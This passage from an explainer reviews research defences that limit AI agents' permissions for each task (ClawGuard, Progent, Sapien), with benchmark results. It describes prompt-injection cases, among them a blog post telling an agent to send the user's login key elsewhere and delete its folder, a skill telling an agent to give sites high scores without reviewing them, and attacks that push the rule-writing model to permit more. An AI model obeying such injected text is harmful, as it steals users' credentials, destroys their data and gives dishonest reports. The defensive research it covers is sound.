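A model generates Progent's first rules, which can take effect without anyone reading them. In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user sees the rules first. Before an OpenClaw agent uses any tool, its model derives a list of permitted websites, folders and commands from the user's request. The user can edit the list before confirming it. A second set of rules, which no task can override, blocks actions such as accessing stored passwords. If neither set covers an action, ClawGuard prompts the user.

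In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The confirmed rules let the agent fetch pages only from the blog's site and write only to that folder. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to another website and then delete the folder that holds the key. ClawGuard blocks the theft because the task doesn't allow commands and because the permanent rules protect the key's folder.

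Zhao and colleagues tested five models on six existing benchmarks. ClawGuard denied every action that would have needed the user's approval.

| Where the attack was hidden | Attacks stopped without ClawGuard | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and files (three benchmarks) | 93–100% | 99–100% |
| Skills (SkillInject) | 57% | 87% |
| Connectors (MCPTox) | 62% | 90% |
| Connectors (MCP Security Bench) | 76% | 94% |

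ClawGuard helped most against malicious skills and connectors. Models already rejected most instructions in web pages, but an instruction inside a skill looks like part of the tool's normal use. Some attacks still succeeded because, as with the CV screener, the agent needed no extra permission to give a dishonest score. For example, one skill for reviewing websites contained an instruction to give sustainable-energy sites a high score without reviewing them.

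In tests without attacks, OpenClaw kept 87.4% of its usual performance when ClawGuard refused every request for approval, and 95.1% when the user could approve up to three actions per task. The stricter setting lowered performance most on web tasks, to 78.5% of the usual level, because they involve more unfamiliar sites. ClawGuard used about 5% more tokens, so it adds little to the cost of running the model.

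### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in ClawGuard's benchmarks were not designed to get past ClawGuard. An attacker who knows how a defence works can target its weakest part, which here is often the model that writes the rules.

Shi and colleagues tried this against Progent. One attack added a reminder to update the rules to permit the attacker's tools. Another told the model to allow every tool when updating the rules, and a third used a program to search for effective injections. The researchers approved every new permission automatically to simulate a careless user. The attacks still succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones.

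A persistent attacker can do better against some systems. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested a program that rewrote each injection up to 100 times, using feedback on why the previous versions had failed. The program never got past ideal policies. When a model chose the policies, the attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the office, Slack or travel ones. The system enforced the policies, but some that the model chose allowed too much.

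Tiffany and colleagues used a harsher test for Sapien, a Google system. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies can specify the order of actions and refer to earlier results. For the refund, the agent must first read the transactions. It can then send money only to someone who paid the user in the past week, and only the amount of that payment.

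These policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62–85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. Simple lists of permitted tools stopped about half as many attacks in Toolathlon. Agents using Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones.

This test measures the policy alone, so the results aren't comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which also reflects the model's own resistance. Suppose an attacker can hijack a model in 1% of attempts and the policy allows 20% of attacks. If the two were independent, 0.2% of attempts would succeed. The true figure could be higher, because an injection that stays close to the task is more likely both to hijack the model and to be allowed by the policy.

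### Whether a model can write its own limits

Even when the same model writes the rules and acts as the agent, it can write the rules under safer conditions. Sapien's policy writer sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's email can't influence it. If the request refers to a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list may then be able to influence that part of the policy.

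The model that writes the rules also has to be good at it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, small models wrote rules for Progent that had gaps. Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested ClawGuard on suspicious skills from a public marketplace. With the weakest model, ClawGuard raised the share of data thefts blocked from 41% to only 67%. That model wrote the task's rules and also judged whether the skills were safe, and it made mistakes in both.

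Even a perfect policy writer can't fix an unclear request. If a user asks an assistant to "sort out my finances", almost any payment might be part of the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people who write rules by hand make mistakes too.

### Comparison with a fixed agent

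| System | Who sets the limits | When it asks for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agent | Its designers, before release | Only where the designers require it |
| CaMeL | A model writes the program, developers write the policies | Not for the program itself |
| Progent | A model, with a solver checking changes | When a change adds permissions, unless the owner automates the decision |
| ClawGuard | A model, with the user confirming | Before the task and for actions the rules don't cover |
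| Sapien | A separate model that sees no outside data | Never, because blocked calls go back to the agent |

A mistake in a fixed agent's limits affects everyone who uses it, as the inclusion of flecainide on Utah's drug list did. But experts can study one list for weeks and correct it for everybody. A general assistant that handles 1,000 requests a day needs 1,000 policies a day. If 1% are too broad, only ten requests a day are exposed, but nobody is likely to read enough policies to find them. A policy that is too narrow is easier to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued.

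Per-task limits also protect against fewer kinds of attack than separate narrow agents do. They control what the model can do, but the assistant's software may still hold the keys to every account. A thief who steals those keys, as in the Drift break-in, can bypass the policy. The same theft from a narrow agent with one restricted key would expose much less. A general assistant could get closer to that protection if each service issued it a new key for every task, valid only for the permitted actions and only for a few minutes.

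When tasks can't be predicted, a fixed agent is unrealistic, and limiting permissions for each task is much safer than leaving every tool available. When a job repeats thousands of times, such as renewing prescriptions, there is little reason to have a model write new limits each time. The same maintained platform could run that job under a fixed policy that people have reviewed, without custom software.

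### Per-task limits in products

Chrome's AI agent, a shipped product, works partly this way: it is restricted to websites relevant to the current task. Developers can also add per-task limits to existing agents. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to the coding agent OpenHands. ClawGuard's code is public, and Tiffany and colleagues built Sapien for Google's agent toolkit. These research integrations don't show that any company has turned on such limits for its customers.

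Other software uses broader controls. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source program for running agents. The program has permission modes, asks the user to confirm risky actions and keeps a record for later inspection, but it offers no formal guarantee of safety. A permission mode is easier to understand than a new policy for every request, but it has to be broad enough for every task the user does while it is on.
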